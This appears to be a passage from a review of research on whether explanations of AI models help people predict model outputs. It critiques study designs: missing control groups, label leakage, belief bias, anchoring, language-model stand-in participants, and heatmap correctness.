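LIME's explanation was misleading here. It gave a starting value of 0.91, which points strongly to "positive", and listed five words with weights smaller than 0.04. The edit changed three of these words. Removing all five would still leave 0.91, so a participant who understood the explanation and did the sum correctly would probably have predicted "positive" and been wrong. Evidently, either the label did not depend mainly on the words LIME listed, or their replacements counted heavily against "positive".

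The decision boundary method offered a different edit that would make the label negative: "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events." To use it, a participant had to judge whether "teary" and "devoid" resembled these changes in ways that affected the classifier's output. The prototype was a review that praised another film's director for working around the sappier parts of the screenplay. No important words were marked, so it was unclear what the two reviews had in common.

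Explanations worked better on the review that began "Pretty much sucks". Among participants who saw LIME or prototype explanations, correct answers rose from 3 of 6 to 5 of 6. The edit kept the favourable words, so participants could apply the LIME explanation directly to the new text. But the improvement is only two answers, and participants could also have been correct by repeating the original label.

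Hong and Roth saw a similar pattern when 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers. They did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the edited question, but were unsure when the edit changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Some dropped a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. Overall accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance, while average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

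### Did the explanations cause the gains?

Hase and Bansal write that any improvement in the second round of predictions is attributable only to the explanations. That is too strong. In the forward test, participants also study the 16 examples a second time, and in both tests they answer the same questions twice. All ten groups received explanations, so there is no group that repeated the test without them. The measured gain therefore combines two effects:

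measured gain = effect of the explanations + effect of a second attempt

Participants might predict the model's output better on a second attempt because they have had more practice and time to think, or worse because they are tired or bored.

People can learn a lot about a model from examples alone. Chandrasekaran and colleagues asked people to predict a model's exact answers to questions about photographs. Participants who practised on 50 photographs without learning the model's answers correctly predicted 21% of its answers about new photographs. Those who saw the model's answer after each practice guess correctly predicted 51%. They had picked up its habits, such as usually answering "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. Adding heatmaps or the model's confidence levels made no statistically significant difference.

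But those participants were seeing the examples for the first time. Going over 16 familiar examples again would probably teach people much less.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, measured improvement with practice in a different task. They asked people to choose the best age for someone to start claiming a US Social Security pension, and showed them the right answer after each choice. The average error fell from 3.23 years in the practice round to 2.87 in the test for a group that never received explanations, and from 2.95 to 2.52 for a group that received useful explanations during practice. Without the first group for comparison, the researchers might have credited the explanations with the second group's whole improvement of 0.43 years, even though people improved by 0.36 years without them.

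Other results suggest that a second attempt doesn't always help. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues repeated both the examples and the test items, as Hase and Bansal had, and found changes of −3.4, −0.5 and +0.4 points for their three kinds of explanation. If practice helped their participants, something else cancelled it out. The five changes in Hase and Bansal's own forward test average only +0.2 points, which also shows little sign of a practice effect.

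In their counterfactual test, by contrast, participants improved with all five kinds of explanation, by about 6 points on average. Every kind may have helped a little, or people may have done better simply because they were thinking about the same edits for a second time. If the second attempt alone added 6 points, the prototypes added only about 3.5, which is well within the margin of error. However, participants studied no further examples between the two rounds, so they had less opportunity to improve through practice. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the explanations.

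Participants who happened to do badly in the first round would also tend to improve in the second without any help. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that it didn't explain their main results, because the groups with the largest gains had started above or very close to the overall average.

Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that the four-phase test makes it hard to separate the explanations from growing familiarity with the texts. They argue that it still allows a fair comparison between methods, because every group goes through the same phases. This seems right, but it can show only that one method is better than another, not that either is better than nothing. To find that out, a researcher can have some participants repeat all the phases without explanations and subtract their improvement:

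effect of explanations = gain of the group with explanations − gain of the group without

The number of comparisons is another problem. The table above contains 20 gains, and if explanations had no effect, we would still expect about one of them to pass the 5% threshold by chance. If the 20 tests were independent, the probability of at least two passing would be about 26%, but each response appears in two columns, so this is only a rough guide. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.0025. Neither of the two significant results is close to meeting that threshold.

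With about four tests per combination, the margins of error were also wide, from about 8 to 13 points either way. The gain for LIME on the income data could plausibly be anything from 2 to 20 points. A real gain of 5 points would usually have gone undetected, so the other 18 results are not good evidence that those explanations don't work. Hase and Bansal advise caution for this reason.

The larger study by Novoa-Paradela and colleagues is more informative on this point. It had around 80 people per group, and its results make a gain of more than about 4 points unlikely for any of the three methods. However, it covered only one product and ten test reviews.

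### Letting participants experiment with the model

People may need more than 16 fixed examples to understand a classifier. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let participants change the input and immediately see how the output changed. They recruited 173 online workers and used the same kind of genuine and fake hotel reviews as Lai and Tan. People are bad at telling genuine reviews from fake ones, so participants had few beliefs about the true label that they could confuse with the model's output.

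Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. For each review, they first guessed whether the model had labelled it genuine or fake. They then had up to three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in its label or, ideally, change the label. They couldn't change the experience the review described. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but they couldn't invent a complaint about the staff.

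During training, highlights showed which words had influenced the model and updated as participants typed. The test had no highlights. One test review followed every two training reviews, so participants had less to remember than in Hase and Bansal's forward test. They made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each person saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

Arora and colleagues also randomly assigned some participants to a group that did everything except see explanations. Their comparison therefore allows for practice.

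One model was a linear classifier, and the other was BERT, a much larger language model that Arora and colleagues had trained for the task. For BERT, some groups saw highlights from LIME or from integrated gradients, which scores words using the model's internal calculations. Other groups saw word weights from a simple linear model that they had trained to imitate BERT and that agreed with it on 88% of reviews. One of these groups also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label.

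| What participants saw in training (BERT) | Correct guesses of the label | Test reviews switched to the other label | Average fall in confidence at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Imitator's word weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Imitator's word weights and word list | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

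No explanation produced a clear simulation gain. Even for the linear classifier, where the highlights showed the exact weights the model used, accuracy was 54.5% with explanations and 53.1% without. These results are stronger evidence than Hase and Bansal's on film reviews, because participants could test their ideas on the model and the study had a proper comparison group. They don't rule out small gains, though. For LIME, the plausible range runs from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 5.4.

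The editing task did show a difference. People who had seen the imitator's word weights and word list switched BERT's label on 31.6% of test reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who had seen no explanation. For the linear classifier, seeing the word weights increased the average fall in confidence from 5.9 to 8.9 points. Arora and colleagues call this increase statistically significant, but their reported interval of −0.2 to 6.0 includes zero, so the result is borderline at best.

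A person can learn something about a model without being able to predict its output, which may be why the two tasks gave different results. Someone might know that a certain word pushes BERT towards "fake" and use that to edit a review. To predict the label, they would also have to know how the model weighs that word against all the others. The editing task is close to the counterfactual task that Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed. Running the editing task takes more work than running a test with ready-made edits, because Arora and colleagues had to inspect participants' edits by hand.

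The word list that helped most describes which words matter to BERT in general, not why it made any single decision. Participants used it for about one in five of their edits, even after it had disappeared from the screen. LIME and integrated gradients, which explain single decisions, made no clear difference once the highlights were gone.

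## Ways to predict the model without using the explanation

Participants can't copy an output they haven't seen, but they may still predict it correctly without learning anything about how the model works. Sometimes the explanation reveals the answer. Participants can also answer the question themselves and assume the model will give the same answer. In counterfactual simulation, they can repeat the model's answer to the unedited input. Researchers have found a way to prevent each of these shortcuts, but preventing one often leaves participants able to use another.

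### When the explanation gives away the answer

Explanations written in ordinary sentences are especially prone to label leakage, because they tend to use the same words as the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, give the example of a commonsense question that asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The options were passing out, death and exhaustion, and the model's explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". Anyone who reads that can tell that the model chose exhaustion, even without seeing the question.

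Excluding explanations that give away the answer would leave very few to test. Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people do this about 85% of the time on these questions, and about 97% of the time on a second task, deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Hase and colleagues don't consider this leakage a fault in itself, and it is hard to see how a good reason for an answer could avoid hinting at it.

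They therefore score leaking and non-leaking explanations separately. A simulator, which can be a person or another model, predicts each output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. Counting a correct prediction as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, the effect of an explanation on one item is

effect = prediction from input and explanation − prediction from input alone

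The effect is +1 if the explanation corrected a wrong prediction, −1 if it spoiled a right one, and 0 otherwise. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone. The leakage-adjusted score gives both groups equal weight, however many items each contains:

adjusted score = ½ × (average effect of leaking explanations + average effect of non-leaking explanations)

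Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak. Adding the explanations helps the simulator get 18 more outputs right on those 90 items, but it gets one fewer right on the other ten. The ordinary simulation gain is 17 percentage points. The adjusted score is only 5 points, the average of the 20-point gain on the leaking items and the 10-point loss on the others.

The gap can be much bigger with real explanations. On the sentence task, the simulator correctly predicted 93.7% of one model's outputs when given its explanations, but the adjusted score was −15.8 points because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead the simulator.

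The adjustment limits the influence of leakage but doesn't remove it. A leaking explanation still scores +1 whenever the simulator would have been wrong without it, and half of the final score comes from leaking explanations. The other half can depend on very few items. If 97% of explanations leak, it comes from the remaining 3%.

Leakage may also help explain why ratings are a poor guide to usefulness. Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings of explanations from online workers. Of the measures they compared, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the answer.

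Another remedy is to test people on a different input from the one explained, as Hase and Bansal also did. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) argues for this partly because of leakage and partly because an explanation isn't much use if people need a new one for every input. If a model answers that eagles can fly and gives the reason that all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too, which they couldn't predict from the answer about eagles alone.

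GPT-4 failed a test of this kind. It answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca because people in a Muslim-majority country don't commonly eat pork. But it answered no when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues had language models write ten new questions for each explanation. Human annotators decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question, and the researchers dropped the more than 40% of questions for which it implied none. They defined an explanation's precision as the share of the remaining questions on which the model's actual answer matched the implied one. For yes-or-no questions, precision was between 77% and 84%, depending on the model and on whether it wrote the explanation before or after its answer. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations.

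The annotators seem to have relied on the explanations. When the researchers made the model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But precision doesn't measure how much the explanations improved the annotators' predictions, because nobody predicted the answers without one. The annotators were also allowed to fill gaps with common sense, which people and GPT-4 largely share, so some of the matches might have occurred without any explanation.

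### When participants answer the question themselves

Belief bias is people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion instead of by its logic. For example, if all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. The same argument about cats is equally valid, but people are more likely to reject the one about birds. González and colleagues argue that belief bias also affects simulation tasks, where people tend to predict the answer they believe.

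The study had 123 participants. It used the model with the last-word rule and an ordinary model that answered about 75% of the questions correctly. Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw the ten words that mattered most to the model's answer, according to either integrated gradients or plain gradients, a simpler method that measures how sensitive the output is to each word. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted each model's answer.

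| Explanation | Ordinary model | Last-word model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 16% |
| Plain gradients | 79% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 58% |

Integrated gradients did better with the ordinary model but worse with the last-word model, and the second difference is statistically significant. A researcher who tested only the ordinary model would therefore reach the opposite conclusion. Participants could do well on the ordinary model just by finding the true answer. Those who saw integrated gradients gave the true answer 88% of the time, slightly more often than they gave the model's answer.

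González and colleagues also added sentences designed to fool models but not people to the passages. With these additions, participants who saw plain gradients for the ordinary model gave its answer 49% of the time and the true answer 60% of the time. (The two answers can be the same, so the figures add up to more than 100%.) So even with the output hidden and an explanation on the screen, people often gave their own answer instead of predicting the model's.

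These experiments suggest testing a model that often disagrees with people, or adding material that misleads only the model. Another remedy is to use an invented subject that participants have no beliefs about, such as the alien diets in the study by Lage and colleagues.

However, González and colleagues' design allowed leakage. Participants saw highlights on the same passage they were tested on, and the highlighting methods picked out words that affected where the model's answer began and ended, which could include the answer itself. The researchers limited the highlights to ten words for this reason, but ten words can easily cover a short answer. Some of the increase from 16% to 69% may therefore have come from participants reading the answer in the highlights.

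Explanations can teach people about the question instead of the model, and balancing a test set by whether the model was right doesn't control for this. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* includes a control, using the language model GPT-5-mini in place of human participants. Three smaller models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini was given one model's answer to a question and had to predict that model's answer to another question about the same passage.

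When GPT-5-mini also saw the step-by-step reasoning of one of these models, Llama 3, its predictions of Llama's answers improved by 24.0 percentage points. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports that Llama's reasoning also improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of the other two models, by 18.2 points on average. So about three quarters of the gain didn't depend on the reasoning coming from the model being predicted.

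According to the reasoning in one example, a question about when an "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded had no answer because the passage didn't mention that office. That helps predict any competent model's answer. The three models may also share habits, in which case some of the 18.2 points would reflect real knowledge of how such models behave. Researchers could run the same control with people by giving some of them another model's explanation.

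### When participants repeat the model's earlier answer

Counterfactual simulation prevents participants from reading the answer off the explanation, but they can still copy the model's answer to the original question, which is known as anchoring. If the model changes its answer on a share f of the edited questions, a participant who always repeats the original answer scores 1 − f.

Hong and Roth tested this with 50 yes-or-no questions, each edited in seven ways. Three language models each wrote one version freely. The other four versions followed fixed recipes:

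- replacing a key term with a closely related one
- strengthening or weakening a word such as "all" or "some"
- adding background facts
- adding an "if" clause that changes an assumption

One original question, for example, was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The "if" version added the condition that someone modified them to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

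The 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. The table compares their accuracy with the score from always repeating the original answer, calculated from the change rates that Hong and Roth report for each kind of edit. The comparison is rough because Hong and Roth measured those rates separately from the human study.

| Edit | Always repeating | People, no explanation | People, with explanation |
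|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 50% | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 48% | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 48% | 58% | 58% |
| "If" clause | 47% | 36% | 40% |
| Background facts | 65% | 76% | 82% |
| Related term | 60% | 76% | 80% |
| Stronger or weaker word | 60% | 82% | 84% |

People did best on the three kinds of edit for which repeating the original answer works best. Without explanations, they averaged 78% on those three and 49% on the other four, which is no better than guessing. With explanations, the averages were 82% and 50%, so the explanations hardly helped on the four harder kinds.

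We would expect this pattern if many participants were repeating the original answer, and some wrote that they were. They must have done something else as well, since 78% is well above what repeating alone would score. Hong and Roth didn't count how often people repeated an answer. Their instructions had also suggested the strategy, giving "same conditions, same answer" as a typical way to reason, alongside its opposite for questions that reversed a condition.

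They did measure anchoring in the language models that took the same kind of test:

anchoring = share of predictions that match the model's original answer

They calculated this with and without explanations for two language-model judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1. When the judges saw GPT-4's explanations, anchoring fell in 26 of 28 comparisons, usually by less than 10 percentage points. It fell much further on questions GPT-4 had originally got wrong, by 20 to 30 points for the edits that language models wrote freely.

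Hong and Roth treat the larger drops as a sign that explanations correct a harmful bias. That doesn't follow, because the judge has to predict GPT-4's answer, and GPT-4 may well repeat its mistake. A judge that works out the true answer will also repeat fewer of GPT-4's wrong answers, so anchoring can fall just because the judge has started relying on its own knowledge.

A better measure would separate cases where the model's answer changed from cases where it stayed the same, much as a verification study should separate wrong labels from right ones. An explanation helps if participants predict the original answer less often when the model's answer changed, but no less often when it stayed the same. Researchers can also choose edits that change the output half the time, as Hase and Bansal did.

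### Language models as stand-in participants

Human studies are slow and expensive, so many researchers now have language models make the predictions instead. Some early evidence supported this. Chen, Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements of what an explanation implied with those of their annotators, using a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's agreement with the annotators was 0.49, close to the annotators' agreement with each other, which was 0.50. GPT-3.5's agreement with the annotators was lower, at 0.34.

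Other comparisons have been less favourable. Hase and colleagues used a small language model, T5, as their simulator, and three of the researchers did the same task by hand on 600 items. Explanations corrected T5's prediction on 159 of those items, but corrected the researchers' predictions on only 50 of the 159. Of the 85 explanations that misled T5, only 23 misled the researchers.

In the study by Hong and Roth, GPT-3.5 gave the same prediction as people about 60% of the time, and GPT-4.1, the stronger judge, about 57%. Two people guessing at random between "yes" and "no" would agree about half the time. Explanations improved GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 15 points on average but people's by only 2. Part of that difference is because the language models, unlike the people, could decline to answer.

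Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested whether language models standing in for people need the explanations at all. They had four language models, none with more than 15 billion parameters, predict the outputs of classifiers that sorted film reviews by sentiment, biographies by profession, news stories by topic and short messages by emotion. The researchers chose the texts so that each classifier was right on half of them.

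In the condition with the least information, a stand-in received only a description of the task, the class names and the text to classify, without any explanations or classifier outputs. Scores still exceeded 0.7 on several datasets.

That is surprisingly high. Let r be the share of the classifier's right outputs that the stand-in matches, and w the share of its wrong outputs. On a balanced set,

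score = ½r + ½w

Since r can't exceed 1, the right outputs contribute at most 0.5, which is also the score for always giving the true label. A score of 0.7 therefore needs at least 0.2 from the wrong outputs, so ½w ≥ 0.2 and w ≥ 0.4. This means the stand-in gave the same wrong label as the classifier on at least 40% of the classifier's errors, without access to any of the classifier's outputs.

The most likely reason is that some texts are ambiguous or have doubtful official labels, so many readers would make the same "mistake". The same calculation applies to people. Hase and Bansal's participants averaged 70.7% on a balanced set of income data before they saw any explanations, so they must have matched at least 41% of that classifier's errors. Unlike the stand-ins, though, they had already seen some of the classifier's outputs.

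For three of the four stand-ins, the most helpful kind of explanation generally raised scores by only one to three points. The fourth, Llama 3.1, scored lower with explanations than without. On one set of film reviews, stand-ins given only the class names chose the true label more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier only about half the time. Poché and colleagues also explicitly told one stand-in to reproduce the classifier's output even when it disagreed, which generally made its predictions worse.

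The quality of the explanations seemed to matter little. In a test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked "dentist" to terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another gave only "Professor", "Faculty" and similar words as evidence against "dentist". The average score was 0.712 with both methods. Poché and colleagues add that this doesn't prove the stand-ins ignored the explanations, which may have contained little the stand-ins didn't already know. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

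### What happens when the class names are hidden

One way to stop stand-ins from solving the task themselves is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 0" and "Class 1". A stand-in then can't answer "surgeon" without first working out from the examples and explanations which label means surgeon.

Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with a deliberately empty explanation that only names the predicted class, such as "surgeon". When the class names were visible, scores were only 0.2 points higher than with no explanation. When the names were hidden, scores were 13.8 points higher than with no explanation and 2.2 points higher than with the best real explanation method.

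The empty explanation worked because it told the stand-in that "Class 0", for example, meant surgeon. The stand-in could then sort the biographies using its own knowledge, as before, without learning anything about how the classifier made its decisions. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, since words like "scalpel" would reveal the classes just as well. Poché and colleagues recommend including an empty explanation as a comparison whenever the class names are hidden, because a real method that can't beat it may only be revealing the names.

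Researchers can also choose behaviour that is hard to predict from knowledge of the task. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, searched for odd responses in ordinary conversations with language models, then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. A person can't predict whether the new names will make a difference just from knowing the correct range.

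In a study by Karvonen and colleagues, a stand-in, Claude Opus 4.8, read each conversation and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone, and the result was similar with stand-ins from OpenAI and Google. The tools did change the stand-in's answers, but the cases in which they helped were offset by others in which they misled it or missed what mattered.

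### Which of these results apply to people

People can also use these shortcuts. An explanation that names the class reveals it to a human reader just as it does to a language model, and the 40% calculation holds for any participant. González and colleagues observed belief bias in people directly. The evidence for anchoring in people is weaker because it comes from some participants' written comments and the pattern of their scores.

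Poché and colleagues tested stand-in models rather than people, so it is only a conjecture that explanations would change people's predictions as little as they changed the stand-ins'. The stand-ins were fairly small, answered without reasoning first, and had almost certainly been trained on similar material. People have less relevant knowledge for many of these tasks, so they might rely on explanations more, but they also get tired and forget what they have read, which might make them rely on explanations less.

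Language models standing in for people can still help researchers find flaws in a test before people take it. If a stand-in can predict most of the outputs without an explanation, or does just as well with an empty explanation as with the real one, the researchers have good reason to change the items.

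## Whether predicting the model shows understanding

Predicting a model's outputs well may not show that participants understand the model, even when the researcher has ruled out every shortcut. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), however, treats both simulation tasks as tests of whether people have an accurate mental model of how the AI decides.

People can often predict things they can't explain. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, divide understanding into separate abilities, including predicting what a system will do, explaining how it works and assessing whether an output is adequate. In their example of an AI system that ranks job applicants, a careers consultant with enough experience might predict how a new applicant will fare without knowing how the system turns an application into a rank. Buschmeier and colleagues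 (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, similarly distinguish knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case.

A person may be able to reproduce a process step by step and still not understand it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) illustrates this with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook.

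A researcher can record whether participants predict the outputs correctly, whether they can state the model's rule, and whether they feel they understand it. These measures often give different results.

### Curves, heatmaps and a simulated AI

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues took all three measures from the same 200 people. Participants saw a jagged curve with a heatmap over it and predicted whether an AI would assign the curve to Class A or Class B.

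The researchers simulated the AI. They built each curve from random steps, then added a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B at a random place. The AI's label always matched the class. The random steps also produced peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people had little chance of spotting the added one without help.

The heatmap marked the part of the curve that decided the label, but not whether it was a peak or a valley. To find the label, participants had to look at the curve itself and work out that a peak meant A and a valley meant B. They also had no prior beliefs about abstract curves to rely on.

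Everyone made 20 practice predictions, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. The heatmap stayed on the screen throughout. For one group, it was centred on the deciding feature of the curve. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered that feature. They call this percentage the explanation's correctness.

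After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Two coders counted a description as correct if it mentioned localised peaks or valleys.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Mean accuracy | Stated the rule | Stated a wrong rule | Stated no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 37 | 9 |
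| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 33 | 13 |

### A threshold or a floor?

Accuracy fell unevenly as the heatmaps got worse. For each comparison between groups, Baer and colleagues asked whether accuracy had fallen at all and whether they could rule out a fall of at least 10 percentage points (two extra mistakes in 20).

Accuracy was 6.6 points lower in the 85% group than in the 100% group, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. Neither test was conclusive, so a slightly misplaced heatmap may not reduce accuracy at all, or may reduce it considerably. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant 8.1 points from 85% to 70%. It fell by only 1.9 points from 70% to 55%, and the researchers could rule out a fall of 10 points.

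They see this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors make little difference. A simpler reading is that accuracy fell steadily until it was close to the level of guessing. The 70% group averaged 54.4% on a task where guessing gives 50%. A further fall of 10 points would have put people well below that level, so ruling it out is little evidence of a threshold.

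The spread of scores also suggests that most participants in the two lowest-scoring groups were guessing. If everyone guesses on 20 two-way questions, their scores have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. In these groups it was 13.1 and 12.5 points.

The average is misleading for the 100% group too, because few people scored near it. Of its 51 participants, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test items right, which a guesser would do about 0.6% of the time. Many of the others stayed near chance. If 23 people averaged 92% and the other 28 guessed, the group would average 69%. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 75%. Worse heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to answer, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

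It is unclear why so many people failed with fully correct heatmaps. Some may have looked only at the colours. Across the four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap when asked about the AI's pattern, and six of them had fully correct heatmaps.

### Good predictors with the wrong rule

In the 100% group, people who could state the rule nearly always predicted well, but many good predictors couldn't state it:

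| Test score | Stated the rule | Stated a wrong rule | Stated no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 16 of 20 | 12 | 9 | 2 | 23 |
| Below 16 of 20 | 2 | 22 | 4 | 28 |

So 11 of the 23 people who predicted the AI well described its rule wrongly or not at all. Wrong descriptions in the study mentioned features such as the curve's overall trend or how much it varied.

These people may have known more than they could say. Psychologists have studied this possibility for decades by showing people strings of letters that follow a hidden grammar. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of this work, cites an experiment in which participants classified new strings correctly 65% of the time even when they said they were guessing.

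*Auditory perceptual maps in humans and mice share common structures* found a mismatch much like the one with the curves. In the study, 152 people had to learn to tell sounds apart by trial and error. When the sounds differed in how irregular their accents were, 41% of people learned the task, and about half of those couldn't state the rule.

Knowledge of this kind does not appear in every experiment. *Learning to exploit a hidden predictor in skill acquisition* describes a game in which players could do better by using a hidden rule. The 11 players who showed no knowledge of the rule in interviews did no better than a control group that played without a hidden rule.

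Either explanation is possible for the 11 good predictors. The coders initially disagreed on 27 of the 200 descriptions, and an abstract curve is hard to describe, so some of the nine "wrong" answers may have been clumsy versions of the right one. Hidden knowledge seems to explain a missing answer better than a wrong one, although people asked for a rule may feel obliged to supply one. Baer and colleagues suggest interviewing participants or having them think aloud, since one written question can't show which explanation is right.

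Other people stated the rule but predicted poorly. In the 85% group, 9 of the 17 who stated it got fewer than 16 test items right. A misplaced heatmap may be part of the reason, because knowing that peaks mean A is less useful when the highlighted stretch also includes a neighbouring dip. A participant's score therefore depends on both knowing the rule and having the information needed to apply it.

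### Describing a model without predicting it better

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) report a mismatch in the other direction. They recruited 43 people with some machine learning experience, excluded one, and gave everyone two tasks about models meant to detect trains and buses in photographs.

In the model selection task, participants chose which of two models was more likely to be right about a photograph. The researchers had trained one model properly and the other on photographs with the wrong labels, so it had in effect learned to detect cars. In the counterfactual simulation task, participants saw a photograph, a model's prediction and a copy of the photograph with a large region blurred, and said whether the prediction would change.

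One group saw no explanations. The others saw heatmaps from one of two standard methods (SmoothGrad or GradCAM) or "oracle" heatmaps that the researchers designed to be as helpful as possible. In the model selection task, the oracle's highlighting always indicated the correct answer. Half of the groups with heatmaps saw them only while studying 32 examples, and the other half also saw them during the test.

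No kind of heatmap clearly improved accuracy on either task. Even with the oracle on the screen during the test, people chose the better model 75.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those without explanations. On the blurring task, the figures were 68.1% and 56.9%. With about six people per group, gains of this size could be real or due to chance. The result closest to significance was a decrease in accuracy among people who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps during the test, who chose the better model only 48.9% of the time.

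Im and colleagues conclude that explanations nevertheless helped people describe the models more accurately. Their counts support this only for the oracle, and only in one task:

| What participants noticed | No explanation | Standard heatmaps | Oracle heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model mistakes cars for trains or buses | 1 of 6 | 3 of 24 | 5 of 12 |
| Blurring doesn't change a "no train or bus" prediction | 5 of 6 | 3 of 24 | 4 of 12 |

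The improvement in the first row could easily be chance, but the decline in the second row is harder to attribute to chance. If standard heatmaps had no effect on what people noticed, a gap as wide as 5 of 6 versus 3 of 24 would appear only about 0.2% of the time. One participant with GradCAM heatmaps thought the model had trouble with vehicles seen at an angle. The heatmaps may have drawn people's attention to details of single photographs and away from a simple overall pattern.

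The group without explanations shows the mismatch more clearly. Five of its six members noticed that blurring never turned a "no" into a "yes". About half of the test photographs contained no train or bus. Someone who applied the rule to those and guessed on the rest would score about 75%, but the group averaged 56.9%. Perhaps they worked out the rule only when asked to describe the model at the end, or perhaps they already knew it but didn't use it. *Prediction, Explanation, and Control*, which tests people on simple systems, notes that the same knowledge may be easier to use for one task than for another.

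### Feeling that one understands

Participants' own sense of understanding was the least informative of the three measures. Baer and colleagues asked participants to rate five statements, including one that they understood how the AI worked. The share who agreed with that statement was 59% in the 100% group, 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group, although only 6 of the 98 people in the last two groups could state the rule. Both of these groups had also just completed 20 practice rounds in which feedback showed them that their predictions were right only about half the time.

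Ratings did not track success in Hase and Bansal's study, but whether they do may depend on the quality of the explanations. In the heatmap study, people who saw fully correct heatmaps and gave higher ratings tended to predict better, with correlations between .28 and .43 for the five statements (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). With less correct heatmaps, most of the correlations were close to zero. An exploratory analysis of the group with fully correct heatmaps found the relationship only among people who were already predicting well.

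If this holds up, ratings are least reliable when the explanations are poor, which is when a researcher most needs a warning.

### What a simulation score can miss

A participant who has the wrong rule can still score well if it usually gives the same answers as the right one. For example, a model might refuse loans to everyone in certain postcodes, while a participant believes that it refuses people with low incomes. If the two rules give the same decision for 90 of 100 applicants, the participant predicts those 90 outputs correctly and gets the other ten wrong, such as those for wealthy people in the refused postcodes. A simulation task can expose the mistake only if the researcher includes enough applicants for whom the two rules give different decisions.

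Whether the mistake matters depends on what the participant needs to do. Someone who wants to know which applications will probably fail can manage with the wrong rule, but an auditor checking for discrimination needs to know what the model is using.

A good score may also depend on having the explanation at hand. In the experiment by Arora and colleagues, people who could see a linear model's word weights while editing hotel reviews changed its label on 36.7% of them, compared with 8.2% for people without explanations. Once the explanations were removed, the rates were 16.0% and 15.0%. The first group had used the explanations well but had apparently learned little from them that helped change the label on new reviews. The curve experiment can't show whether people learned from its heatmaps or only used them, because the heatmaps stayed on the screen during the test.

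### Is prediction at least a minimum?

Baer and colleagues accept that understanding a model takes more than predicting its output, but they defend prediction as a minimal requirement. They argue that an explanation is unlikely to improve decisions in practice if it can't help people predict a simple model under controlled conditions. On this view, a bad score is a reason to doubt the explanation, even though a good score proves little.

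The defence of prediction as a test of understanding is plausible for explanations meant to teach people how a model behaves. It would fail as a general rule if an explanation could help people catch a model's errors without helping them predict its outputs.

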